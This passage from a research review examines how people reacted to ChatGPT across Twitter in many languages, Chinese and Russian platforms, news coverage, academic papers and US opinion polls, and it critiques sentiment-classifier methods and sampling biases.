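The best evidence that results depend on the platform comes from Russian. The team collected 40,866 Russian-language posts from VKontakte, a social network popular in Russia, and scored them with the same classifier it had used for Russian tweets. Posts about chatbots averaged 0.123, compared with 0.220 for VKontakte in general, a gap of about 0.10. On Twitter, the gap was 0.42. Posts about image generators scored well above average on VKontakte but well below average on Twitter.

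### Topics, regulation and culture

Leiter and colleagues had also found that English tweets were more positive than those in Japanese, Spanish, French and German. The gap was small and narrowed over ChatGPT's first ten weeks. Sentiment declined in English, French and German, while in Japanese and Spanish it started low and rose.

They attribute the differences to the topics people discussed. English had the largest shares of tweets about business and about science and technology, which drew few negative comments. French and German tweets were more often about education and news, and news had the highest proportion of negative tweets. In Japanese, the share of tweets about news fell over the ten weeks while the shares about business and technology rose, as sentiment improved. Fukuma and Noda also found that late joiners in Japan wrote more about using existing AI. The change in topics could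 therefore account for the rise in Japanese sentiment even if opinions of ChatGPT did not improve.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Leiter and colleagues did not compare tweets on the same topic across languages. They also scored machine translations, which may have flattened jokes and polite phrases, and they had no baseline of ordinary tweets. Both teams scored French tweets lower than English ones, but in the 14-language study, French scores slightly higher than English after adjusting for ordinary tweets.

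Regulation explains less of the difference in sentiment between languages. Murayama and colleagues suggest that French approval may reflect public support for AI in a country wary of regulating it too strictly, and that Japanese sentiment was stable because Japan had few rules on AI. But Japanese sentiment stayed well below its baseline, so light regulation did not always come with approval. Italian tweets about chatbots had scored around −0.5 since ChatGPT's release, months before Italy banned it, so the ban can't be the main reason for the low Italian average.

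The team also mentions culture as a possible reason for the low Japanese, Chinese and Russian scores but does not test it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues did, and found less approval in more individualistic countries. This seems to conflict with the high scores for French and English, the languages of several very individualistic countries. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the scores are grouped by language rather than country. The English average includes tweets from Nigeria and Pakistan, where people often tweet in English, as well as from the United States.

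For Japan, at least, a later survey is consistent with the tweets. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes a 32-country survey by the research firm Ipsos, in which about 1,000 Japanese respondents were much more pessimistic about AI than people elsewhere. The survey concerned AI in general and took place well over a year after ChatGPT's launch, so it only weakly supports a finding about early tweets.

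### What people asked ChatGPT

Murayama and colleagues also extracted the text of 507,714 exchanges with ChatGPT from screenshots that people had tweeted. Screenshots were most common in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where they made up 11% to 14% of tweets about ChatGPT, compared with about 8% in most other languages.

Five people sorted a sample of 6,553 exchanges, about 500 per language, by purpose. About 36% were searches for information, 26% asked for an opinion or recommendation, 22% asked for help with work or a creative project, 6% were conversation, and 5% were jokes or riddles. The coders agreed well (kappa 0.842), and the team trained a classifier on their labels to sort the remaining exchanges.

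The team concluded that Chinese speakers mainly used ChatGPT as a search engine, while Italians more often wanted help with tasks or entertainment. In the hand-labelled sample, Japanese and Portuguese speakers were more inclined to chat with it, and Turkish speakers were more inclined to ask about politics and economics. Japanese users also called it "ChatGPT-kun", adding an honorific that might be used for a younger colleague.

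Some of these contrasts disappear outside Twitter. The team applied its classifier to WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Searches made up 43% of its conversations in both Chinese and Italian, and eight of the 14 languages had a higher share of searches than Chinese. Only 0.3% of Italian conversations were for humor. WildChat isn't a fair sample either, since its users got free access in return for sharing their conversations, and more than half of the German conversations began with the same request for ten keywords. Still, the mismatch is a reminder that people tweeted only the exchanges they thought worth sharing.

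### Getting an account in Arabic

Access to ChatGPT was a major subject of Arabic tweets. In *ChatGPT across Arabic Twitter*, Al-Khalifa, Alhumaidhi and colleagues (2023) sorted about 34,800 tweets into topics with BERTopic. The largest topic, with 49% of the tweets, was a general one about chatbots and search engines. The next largest, with 12%, was requests for help creating an account in Egypt. Smaller topics covered registering from Saudi Arabia with an American phone number and getting ChatGPT to work in Libya. Murayama and colleagues also found Arabic tweets offering ChatGPT accounts for sale.

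Sentiment scores could underestimate interest in ChatGPT wherever OpenAI did not offer the service. People who ask how to get an account want to use it, but their requests may contain no positive words, and complaints about being shut out would count as negative.

Sarcasm makes Arabic tweets even harder to score. One student expressed worry in cheerful words, writing "Great" and adding that by graduation ChatGPT would be doing everything and nobody would need their degrees. Another person mocked fears about jobs by pointing out that Egypt still employs men to press the buttons in lifts.

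Two further Arabic studies aim to build better classifiers. *Arabic ChatGPT Tweets Classification Using RoBERTa and BERT Ensemble Model*, by Mujahid, Kanwal and colleagues, combines two transformer models to label opinions. *Arabic Sentiment Analysis for ChatGPT Using Machine Learning Classification Algorithms* (2024), by Gharaibeh, Aljaidi and colleagues, uses 2,247 tweets that language specialists labeled as positive or negative, although neither label fits a request for help with an account well.

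### Weibo and other Chinese platforms

People in mainland China mostly discussed ChatGPT on Chinese platforms such as Weibo, which resembles Twitter. According to the news site What's on Weibo, ChatGPT became a hot topic there around the Spring Festival in late January 2023, about two months after its launch.

For *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023), Tian, Tong and colleagues collected 145,219 Weibo posts from 49,358 users up to 4 May 2023. They labelled sentiment with XLM-T, the classifier that the Bielefeld and Indianapolis teams had used on tweets. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, 2.3% of the posts about education were positive, 15% were negative and 82.7% were neutral. Posts about AI more generally were 7.6% positive and 18.4% negative. XLM-T had rated 30% to 35% of tweets positive.

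Tian and colleagues suggest that users were frustrated because ChatGPT was hard to reach from the mainland, wrote less natural Chinese and sometimes misunderstood Chinese culture. The findings may also reflect errors by XLM-T, the program that labeled the posts' sentiment. It was trained for this task on tweets in eight languages, not including Chinese, so it may have missed the tone of many posts and labeled them neutral. The researchers don't report checking its labels by hand.

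After GPT-4's release, the negative share of posts about exams and cheating fell from 41.9% to 23.7%, which the team attributes partly to people getting used to ChatGPT and to schools adopting detection tools. A simpler reason may be that far fewer of the posts were about cheating. Before the release, the team found 1,921 posts with the word for "examination" and 1,569 with "cheating". Afterwards, it found 1,325 and 138. If 70% of the cheating posts and 19% of the examination posts were negative in both periods, the combined share would have fallen by about this much. Most of the users were also different, since fewer than a quarter of those in the second period had posted in the first.

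Another comparison of Chinese platforms, *Public emotions on Internet* (2023), found Weibo more positive, with positive posts making up more than half on every AI topic studied. Average emotion about ChatGPT was just above zero on Weibo (0.0048), higher on the video site Bilibili (0.0740) and negative on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (−0.0871). The two comparisons conflict on whether positive or negative posts were more common on Weibo, so neither is a reliable guide to Chinese opinion. But people were less positive about chatbots than about AI art and music, as in the 14 languages on Twitter.

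### A majority of tweets, a minority of languages

About 59% of the tweets naming ChatGPT in the 14-language collection were in English or French, the two languages in which chatbots scored above the baseline. An average of all the tweets therefore depends heavily on English. "The public was positive" is a fair, if generous, summary of English-language Twitter, and it may hold for French, but there is no good evidence that it holds worldwide. In the other 12 languages, people wrote less positively about chatbots than about everyday matters, which could reflect dislike, a drier subject or a poor classifier. Nobody has yet labelled stance by hand, under the same rules, in enough languages to tell which.

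## How newspapers and academic papers described ChatGPT

News stories about ChatGPT contained less negative wording than tweets did. But two researchers who read 671 British headlines found that far more were about dangers than benefits. Both results can be true, because journalists often report alarming things in neutral language.

Most of the evidence comes from five studies. Karanouh used VADER to score headlines about AI and ChatGPT, mainly from large American and European outlets. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, scored whole articles with a version of Twitter-roBERTa, one of the classifiers the Indianapolis team had tested on tweets. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted headlines into themes by hand. Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan (2023), in *ChatGPT in higher education*, coded news articles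 about universities. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage of AI in the six months before the launch with coverage in the six months after.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanouh | 7,989 headlines, 23 Nov 2022 to 29 Mar 2023 | VADER | 43% positive, 38% neutral, 19% negative |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, Jan 2018 to Nov 2023 | Twitter-roBERTa | 28% positive, 66% neutral, 6% negative |
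| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, Jan to May 2023 | hand coding | 37% about impending danger, 13% about benefits |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 100 articles on ChatGPT in universities, from four countries, up to Feb 2023 | hand coding, plus software for tone | cheating a concern in 87; slightly more negative than positive wording |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles mentioning AI, from 18 free news sites, 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | software that labels phrases, plus hand coding | danger mentioned in 38% of articles before the launch and 45% after |

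### Calm wording, alarming subjects

In two rough comparisons using similar software, news was labelled negative less often than tweets, while the positive shares were much closer. VADER labelled 19% of Karanouh's headlines negative and 43% positive, compared with about 30% negative and 40% positive for the tweets in the Fütterer team's much larger collection. Twitter-roBERTa labelled 6% of the articles in the Xian study negative and 28% positive, while the related model XLM-T had labelled 18% to 19% of tweets negative and 30% to 35% positive.

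However, the shares of news headlines rated negative are probably too low. VADER gave a positive score to "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job", probably because of the word "intelligence", since no other word in the headline sounds positive. That word appears 641 times in the collection, so the name of the technology alone may have raised the scores of up to 8% of the headlines. When Karanouh labelled the headlines containing "job" by hand, the number of negative labels nearly doubled.

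The global sample has a different problem. Many of its articles are advertising. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which companies pay to distribute their press releases, supplied 3,076 of the sample's articles, or 12%. Xian and colleagues found that the group of American outlets containing these services was the most positive of three groups, and that national newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* were the least positive. Twitter-roBERTa may also have labelled too few news articles negative, as it did with tweets in the Indianapolis team's test.

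British headlines seem much more alarming when people read them. Roe and Perkins classified 248 of the 671 headlines they studied as "impending danger", including "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Another 77 were about harmful uses or failures, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Only 89 were about benefits. Most of the rest neutrally explained the technology or announced a product. Headlines about danger, misuse or failure outnumbered those about benefits by more than three and a half to one, whereas positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by between four and five to one in the Adelaide team's hand-coded sample.

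These ratios don't measure quite the same thing. A headline that reports somebody's warning counts as being about danger even if the newspaper disagrees with it. The dates also differ. The tweets came from ChatGPT's first week, while more than half of the headlines came from April and May 2023, after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development. The newspapers' political leaning made little difference. The danger theme accounted for 47% of headlines in the *Times*, 34% in the *Telegraph* and 32% in the *Guardian*.

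Ryazanov and colleagues followed the same popular, free news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, before and after the launch. They found that the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842. This is slightly more than a sixfold increase, although they call it tenfold in the paper's abstract.

Software then labelled phrases by the kind of situation they describe. In "Teachers warned parents about AI", for example, it would mark a warning, with the teachers as the speakers and AI as the topic. The share of articles with at least one phrase about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase could come from articles mentioning AI more often, which gives a danger phrase more chances to appear. The share of all labelled phrases that were about danger is a better measure, and it rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

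Roughly four fifths of that rise came from warnings, which tripled as a share of all phrases, and descriptions of risky situations, whose share nearly doubled. The share of phrases about catastrophes, attacks and weapons did not noticeably increase.

Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing danger phrases, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. The increase came partly from stories about specific misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences with only a vague threat from AI also roughly doubled, to almost 30%.

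Newspapers therefore probably covered more alarming subjects than Twitter users did, at least in Britain by the spring of 2023, but did not use more alarming language. An average sentiment score is a poor measure of alarm because alarming news can be written with hardly any emotional language, as in "AI to put quarter of jobs at risk".

### Headlines and the articles under them

Two of the five studies used only headlines, which can differ a lot in tone from their articles. All 100 articles in the Sullivan study contained both positive and negative language, but it is hard to fit both into 12 words, the average length of the headlines in Karanouh's study. Editors usually have to choose one claim, and they have good reason to choose the one that will attract readers.

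A headline can be more negative than its article. For example, an article might quote one professor who says ChatGPT will ruin the essay and another who plans to use it in seminars, and add that their university is still reviewing its rules. A fair reader would call that article mixed, even if its headline were "Chatbot is a disaster for essays, professor warns". Other headlines are deliberately written to withhold the verdict. The *Telegraph* ran "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week – here's how it went", which could introduce a rave review or an account of complete failure.

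Software can add to the difference. Because VADER adds up word values, a small imbalance in each paragraph can produce an extreme score for a long article. If the positive words outweigh the negative ones by the value of four uses of "great" (12.4 in total), the score is

12.4 / √(12.4² + 15) = 0.95

which is close to the maximum of 1, however many neutral sentences the article contains. The same article might have a mildly worried headline with a score below zero.

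Karanouh's study classed 43% of headlines as positive, and the global study classed 28% of articles as positive. This difference doesn't show that headlines were more positive than articles, because the two studies used different programs, outlets and dates. A proper test would have people label the headline and body of the same articles separately, which neither study did.

### Business news came first

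Company news was the largest theme in the global sample. Xian and colleagues used BERTopic to sort the articles into 100 clusters, and two researchers then assigned each cluster to a broader topic, with very good agreement. Based on the article counts they list, about 22% of articles covered technology companies and their new products, 18% regulation and security, 14% business uses, 12% education and 9% work.

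The most common topics varied by country. Company technology was the topic of 38% of Indian articles. Regulation and security was the most common topic in Britain (31%) and Canada (35%). The alarm in British headlines may therefore not be typical of the English-language press.

Companies were also prominent in the headlines Karanouh studied, where "Google" appeared 476 times, "Microsoft" 441 times and "stock" 396 times. "Job" appeared 172 times, or in about 2% of headlines, and words about ethics, bias and copyright were rarer. Karanouh concludes that the mainstream media and big technology companies were colluding to keep such subjects out of the news.

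Word counts can't show that. The companies were releasing products at the time, which newspapers would normally cover, and a count of "job" misses headlines about workers or layoffs. Karanouh's claim that 65% of the most frequent words were about Big Tech also depends on including general words such as "new", "data" and "chatbot". Company and product names made up only 17%. But the low count for jobs is striking next to the tweets the Adelaide team studied, in which careers were the largest topic.

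Cheating was a major topic in news about ChatGPT and universities. Sullivan and colleagues found concerns about academic integrity in 87 of their 100 articles, and the same number discussed ways to keep students from using ChatGPT. The count of integrity concerns is high partly because discussing academic integrity was one of the grounds for including an article, so the 87% figure can't be applied to all news about ChatGPT and universities.

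The other counts show more balanced coverage. Sixty-two articles described changes to courses or assignments, half mentioned ChatGPT's errors and limitations, and 45 discussed how teachers could use it. Common suggestions included having it explain difficult concepts or write a first draft for the class to criticize. Only ten articles considered whether it might help disadvantaged students, such as those writing in a second language.

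Coverage of education was fairly favorable in larger samples, with a mostly positive tone in the global study. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of ChatGPT in Higher Education*, by Sun, Unlu and Johri, examined 198 American news stories published up to October 2024 and found a mostly positive tone in those about policy changes and teaching practices. Universities normally describe their own new rules and assignments in positive terms, so this tone may reflect how institutions talk more than what teachers thought of ChatGPT.

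### Few students, many executives

Journalists writing about ChatGPT in universities quoted staff more often than students. Sullivan and colleagues studied 100 articles and found that 79 quoted university employees and only 30 quoted students. Nearly half of the articles that quoted staff included at least three of them, while just seven articles quoted more than three students.

Even the figure of 30 overstates how well students were represented. In four of those articles, the only student was Edward Tian, who had built a program for detecting AI-written text, and two others relied on survey results. That leaves 24 articles in which other students spoke for themselves, only slightly more than the 22 that quoted ChatGPT's output or a statement from OpenAI. The sample also includes student newspapers, such as those at Brown and Dartmouth, which presumably quote students more often than the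 national press does.

There may be innocent reasons why the articles quoted students less than staff. ChatGPT came out shortly before the holidays, when many students were away, and staff had to decide on rules before anyone could react to them. Students could also get into trouble for admitting they had used ChatGPT, and in four articles they spoke only on condition of anonymity. Still, readers mostly learned about students' behavior from the people who were trying to control it.

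Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that company heads and governments played a larger role in general AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch. Phrases reporting what someone said rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all labelled phrases, and phrases about leaders rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The researchers read 50 examples of each kind but didn't count who was speaking, and some of the extra speakers were chatbots. The Columbia Journalism Review cites several headlines as examples of alarmist coverage, including "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive'" from the *New York Times*.

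Some of the most alarming quotations came from people who were building AI. In one British headline, Elon Musk was launching a chatbot called TruthGPT after warning of "annihilation", and in another, the head of OpenAI admitted that AI threatened "significant harm". Newspapers that gave a lot of space to technology companies could therefore also publish many warnings, and researchers could classify the same article as business news in one study and as coverage of AI's dangers in another.

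### Did the press drive the reaction online?

Karanouh uses agenda-setting theory, as do Roe and Perkins. The theory is that heavy coverage of a subject makes people think it is important. If it applies here, the press may have shaped what people said about ChatGPT online. But neither study measured how readers reacted, so the theory is an assumption in both.

The timing suggests that the online reaction came before the press reaction. Tweets about ChatGPT were already plentiful in its first week, while Karanouh found only 748 headlines in December and 2,716 in February. In Britain, Roe and Perkins counted 38 headlines in January and 195 in May. Some journalists reported on the excitement, as in a headline that begins "ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, has gone viral".

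However, these totals are weak evidence about cause. Thousands of people can tweet about one article, so a few early stories could have had a large effect. In the first week, people on Twitter were passing on news reports of Stack Overflow's ban.

The press and the public were probably often reacting to the same events. In the global sample, articles about technology companies peaked in the two weeks after Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing the next day. Articles about regulation peaked in May, just after the heads of several AI companies met officials at the White House. Anyone interested in AI could have heard about these events directly from the companies or from others on Twitter.

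The Indianapolis team found that negative tweets became rarer between December and June, while alarming press coverage grew. This counts against the idea that the press simply passed its alarm on to Twitter. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the people tweeting changed during those months and sentiment software misses warnings written in neutral words.

To get further, researchers would need daily counts of articles and tweets. They could then check whether yesterday's news helps to predict today's tweets, beyond what yesterday's tweets already predict:

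tweets today = a + b × tweets yesterday + c × articles yesterday

If c is clearly above zero, a rise in news tends to come before a rise in tweets. Swapping news and tweets tests whether tweets tend to rise first. Neither result would prove that one caused the other, because newspapers might cover an event the day it happens and most people might tweet about it a day later without having read the coverage. Hourly data would be better, since news can spread on Twitter within minutes.

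None of the five studies ran such a test. Ryazanov and colleagues note that coverage of AI rose at about the same time as Google searches for it, but make no claim about which led to the other.

### Two readings of the academic papers

Academics were also quick to write about ChatGPT, and two reviews of their early papers had nearly opposite findings. Leiter and colleagues, the Bielefeld team that analyzed tweets, found that papers mostly presented ChatGPT as an opportunity for society. Watters and Lemanski (2023), in *Universal skepticism of ChatGPT*, found mostly negative sentiment in every discipline.

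The Bielefeld team coded 152 papers. Of these, 48 were preprints, mostly in computer science, and 104 came from a search engine that covers many other fields. Four of the researchers first labelled ten papers without guidelines and often disagreed. They then set guidelines, such as reading only titles and abstracts, and labelled another ten. This time they agreed well (kappa 0.70) on whether a paper described an opportunity, a threat or a mixture.

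Many of the abstracts mentioned no effect on society. Among those that did, papers on medicine and on practical applications mostly described ChatGPT as an opportunity, papers on ethics mostly described it as a threat, and papers on education were almost evenly divided. The computer science preprints were also evenly divided, so it was papers in other fields that made opportunity the more common view overall. Leiter and colleagues also found that papers rating ChatGPT's performance as poor never called it an opportunity.

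Watters and Lemanski reviewed 156 articles published up to early April 2023, all from Scopus, a database of academic journals. They ran the articles through two programs that use different word lists, and both showed mainly negative sentiment. As with the tweets about school bans, an unpleasant subject can lower such scores whatever the author's opinion. Take an invented sentence:

> ChatGPT could help doctors find cancer earlier and avoid fatal mistakes.

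The Bielefeld coders would call this an opportunity, but a word list may count "cancer", "fatal" and "mistakes" as negative. Medicine was the largest field in the Scopus sample, with 64 of the 156 articles, and one of the fields where the Bielefeld team found mostly opportunity. Medical vocabulary therefore probably explains at least some of the disagreement.

Watters and Lemanski warn that the words used to express attitudes vary between subjects, and they decline to draw a general conclusion from the software's scores. They also read papers from business, economics and the social sciences paragraph by paragraph to get a better idea of the authors' attitudes. Their title's claim of "universal skepticism" is stronger than their warning supports.

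The two teams also read different parts of the papers. An abstract usually gives the main result or promise, while the body covers the limitations and risks. An author who thinks ChatGPT will be useful in hospitals may still spend most of an article on privacy, errors and legal liability. One team could correctly classify that article as describing an opportunity while the other correctly found its text mostly negative.

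The choice of papers may have mattered as well. About 12% of the Scopus articles had ethics as a keyword, and 8% had plagiarism. Watters and Lemanski suggest that articles on these subjects came out sooner because they didn't require experiments or approval to study patients. This agrees with the Bielefeld finding that papers on ethics mostly described a threat.

The Bielefeld labels are the better guide to what the authors expected ChatGPT to do, because people assigned them by reading for those expectations. The Scopus scores are more useful as a sign of how much of the writing dealt with problems, although medical vocabulary inflates them. Coding the abstract and full text of the same papers by hand would show how much of the difference is real.

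## What opinion surveys found

In late January 2023, about half of American adults had never heard of ChatGPT. Almost three times as many people expected AI-written text to be bad for society as expected it to be good, although positive tweets about ChatGPT outnumbered negative ones at the time. Both results can be accurate, because polls include people who never post, and poll questions are usually about AI in general.

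### The first polls

The research company YouGov, in its *Daily Survey* (2023), and the Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked Americans about ChatGPT in the same week of January. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) and Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* followed in March.

| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had used it |
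|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 24–27 January | 1,000 adult citizens, online | 47% | about 6% |
| Monmouth | 26–30 January | 805 adults, by telephone | 60% | no figure |
| Pew | 13–19 March | 10,701 adults, online | 58% | 14% |
| Marist | 20–23 March | 1,327 adults | 38% knew "a good amount" or more | 15% had an account |

The two January awareness figures differ by 13 percentage points, probably partly because of the wording. YouGov asked how much people had heard about ChatGPT. Monmouth asked whether they had heard about "A.I. products – such as ChatGPT" that can hold conversations and write essays, so anyone who knew of a similar program could say yes. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell a live interviewer that they hadn't heard of something. Pew's March question was close to YouGov's, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023),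 so the rise from YouGov's 47% to Pew's 58% is a better estimate of how awareness grew.

The surveys also differ in their sampling, since Monmouth and Pew selected people at random, whereas YouGov drew its sample from a panel that anyone can join. YouGov weights its results to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but people who sign up for surveys may still be unusual in other ways. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) excludes such opt-in polls from a comparison of surveys on AI. Roser notes that in one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel.

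On the effects of AI, however, YouGov's results resemble those of the random samples. YouGov asked whether advances in "AI-based text generation" would be good or bad for society, which is closer to the subject of the tweets than most poll questions. Only 13% said good, 36% said bad, 23% said neither and 28% weren't sure. Monmouth asked about AI in general, and 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts of both.

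Monmouth had asked the same question in April 2015, when 11% expected more good and 42% more harm, so most of the wariness was much older than ChatGPT. By 2023, 35% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, up from 12%. The share who worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race also rose, from 44% to 55%, but that could have happened at any time in the eight years between the polls.

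### Concern rose in 2023

The best evidence of a change after the launch comes from a question that Pew Research Center has repeated since 2021. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results so far.

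| Survey dates | More excited | More concerned | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Pew began the December 2022 survey 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, so only the 2021 survey strictly came before it. The 2021 question also used slightly different wording, with a short definition of AI that mentioned recognizing speech and pictures. Even so, concern was almost the same in both surveys, and most people had probably not heard of ChatGPT by mid-December. Concern then rose 14 points by August 2023.

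During much of that time, the tweets in the Indianapolis team's data became less negative, so anyone using them to follow public opinion in the first half of 2023 would probably have got the direction of change wrong.

The rise in concern wasn't simply a result of more people hearing about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, which covers the August 2023 survey of 11,201 adults, divides people by how much they had heard. In December 2022, 26% of adults had heard a lot about AI, and 31% of those were mostly concerned. By August, 33% had heard a lot, and 47% of those were mostly concerned. As a share of all adults, people who had heard a lot and were mostly concerned therefore rose from

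0.26 × 0.31 = 8.1% to 0.33 × 0.47 = 15.5%

That is an increase of 7.4 percentage points, but the group that had heard a lot about AI grew by only 7 points. If few people left the group, newcomers could not account for the whole increase, even if all of them were mostly concerned. Some people who had already heard a lot about AI must then have become more worried. The tweet studies could not establish this kind of change.

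The surveys don't show what caused the change. Alarming headlines became more common that spring, but use of ChatGPT was also spreading, as were stories about cheating and lost jobs. This series had no survey between December and August, so it can't show which of these came just before the rise.

### Who posts, and how much

Twitter users were a minority of Americans and differed from the rest in politics and age. According to Pew Research Center, about 23% of adults used the site in early 2021, with use at 32% among Democrats and people who leaned Democratic and 17% among Republicans and those who leaned Republican. *10 facts About Americans and Twitter* (2022), a repost of a Pew list, puts use at 42% among adults under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 and over.

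Young people and Democrats were also less worried about AI. In YouGov's January poll, 27% of adults under 30 expected AI text generation to be bad for society, compared with 48% of those 65 and over. The figures were 27% for Democrats and 48% for Republicans. A sample with Twitter's mix of ages and parties would therefore have been more favorable to AI than the country as a whole.

But age and party alone probably can't explain the tweets. Only 19% of respondents under 30 and 18% of Democrats in the YouGov poll expected AI text generation to be good for society, so both groups still leaned negative. Young Democrats may have leaned positive, but the sample is too small to tell.

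Even among Twitter users, most wrote very little. For *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023), Pew asked members of its survey panel for their Twitter names and got a sample of 1,002 active accounts. Only 639 of these were public and posted anything between January 2022 and 10 April 2023, so more than a third of the sample would be missing from any collection of public tweets. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, 20% of the users wrote 98% of the tweets.

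An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people have opinions divided roughly as in Pew's December 2022 survey. Each excited person posts about AI ten times, everyone else posts once, and each post matches its writer's opinion.

| Opinion | People | Posts each | Total posts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 64% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 470 | 1 | 470 | 20% |
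| More concerned | 380 | 1 | 380 | 16% |

Excited people make up 15% of the population but write 64% of the posts. As a result, positive posts outnumber negative ones by almost four to one, even though concerned people outnumber excited ones by more than two to one. That ratio of positive to negative posts is fairly close to the one in the Adelaide team's hand-coded tweets.

Counting each person once, as Miyazaki's team did, would correct for this and bring the positive share back down to 15%. But researchers can't correct for people who post nothing. Suppose instead that all 150 excited people post, but only one in ten of the others does, which adds 47 people with mixed feelings and 38 who are concerned. The positive share is then 150 out of 235, again 64%, even when each person is counted once.

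People who didn't post about ChatGPT probably skewed the studies more than people who posted often. Accounts averaged about two tweets each in the Bielefeld data and 2.4 in the data that Rauchfleisch and colleagues used, so most people in those collections can't have posted very often. No one has measured how much more likely ChatGPT's admirers were to post than people who were worried or indifferent.

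Pew collected Twitter names in its survey of 12 to 18 December 2022, and on the same dates it asked panel members whether AI made them excited or concerned. If the same people answered both questions, Pew could compare their views on AI with their tweets. Few of the 639 people who posted may have mentioned ChatGPT, but even a small comparison would be more direct than comparing a national poll with strangers' tweets.

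### Different questions

The same person can enjoy ChatGPT and worry about AI. Someone might tweet a limerick ChatGPT wrote and also tell Pew that the growing use of AI concerns them. The tweet is about one result, while the survey question covers AI in general, from chatbots to facial recognition.

People answer differently when pollsters ask about AI's effect on them personally rather than on society. In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). By comparison, 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

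Early surveys also found that ChatGPT users liked it much better than the general public did. In Pew's March 2023 survey, 35% of those who had tried it called it extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very or not at all useful. Marist found that 68% of Americans had little or no trust in programs like ChatGPT to provide accurate information, compared with 30% of account holders. Since account holders were 15% of the public, these figures imply that about 75% of everyone else distrusted such programs.

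Americans were split 46% to 46% on whether students were more likely to use these programs for learning or for cheating, while users with accounts chose learning by 62% to 38%.

Many people who posted ChatGPT's answers in the first weeks had used it themselves, while very few poll respondents had. This may explain much of the difference between the tweets and the polls. People who already liked the idea were probably more willing to try ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't show that using it made people like it.

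### Opinion since 2023

Overall concern about AI in Pew's surveys has barely changed since August 2023, because large changes in different age groups largely cancelled out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults were mostly concerned in both 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

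The change among young adults casts doubt on the idea that using chatbots makes people more favorable to AI. Most adults under 30 now use chatbots, so if using them reliably reduced worry, concern should have fallen in this group. They are also as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. Using chatbots may still have reassured some people while other worries, such as job losses, grew faster. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

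Polls by Bentley University and Gallup suggest a somewhat different history. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Pew's figures for concern dipped slightly over the same period and then recovered, but each change was at most two points and could be chance. The two series also don't have to move together, because people can change their minds about whether AI does more harm than good and still be "concerned" about it.

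More recent polls have found mostly negative views of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults run from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. More adults than before worried about the pace of AI, and young adults drove an increase in concern about its effects on education and the environment.

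Roser's comparison of five surveys helps show how much these results depend on the question. All five, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, used random samples and found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied greatly. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer, and people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited by almost six to one (52% to 9%). In Quinnipiac's, almost nine in ten people took a side, and those who expected AI to do more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good by only 1.6 to one (55% to 34%). Pollsters therefore have much the same difficulty with mixed opinions as the researchers who had to decide which tweets were neutral.

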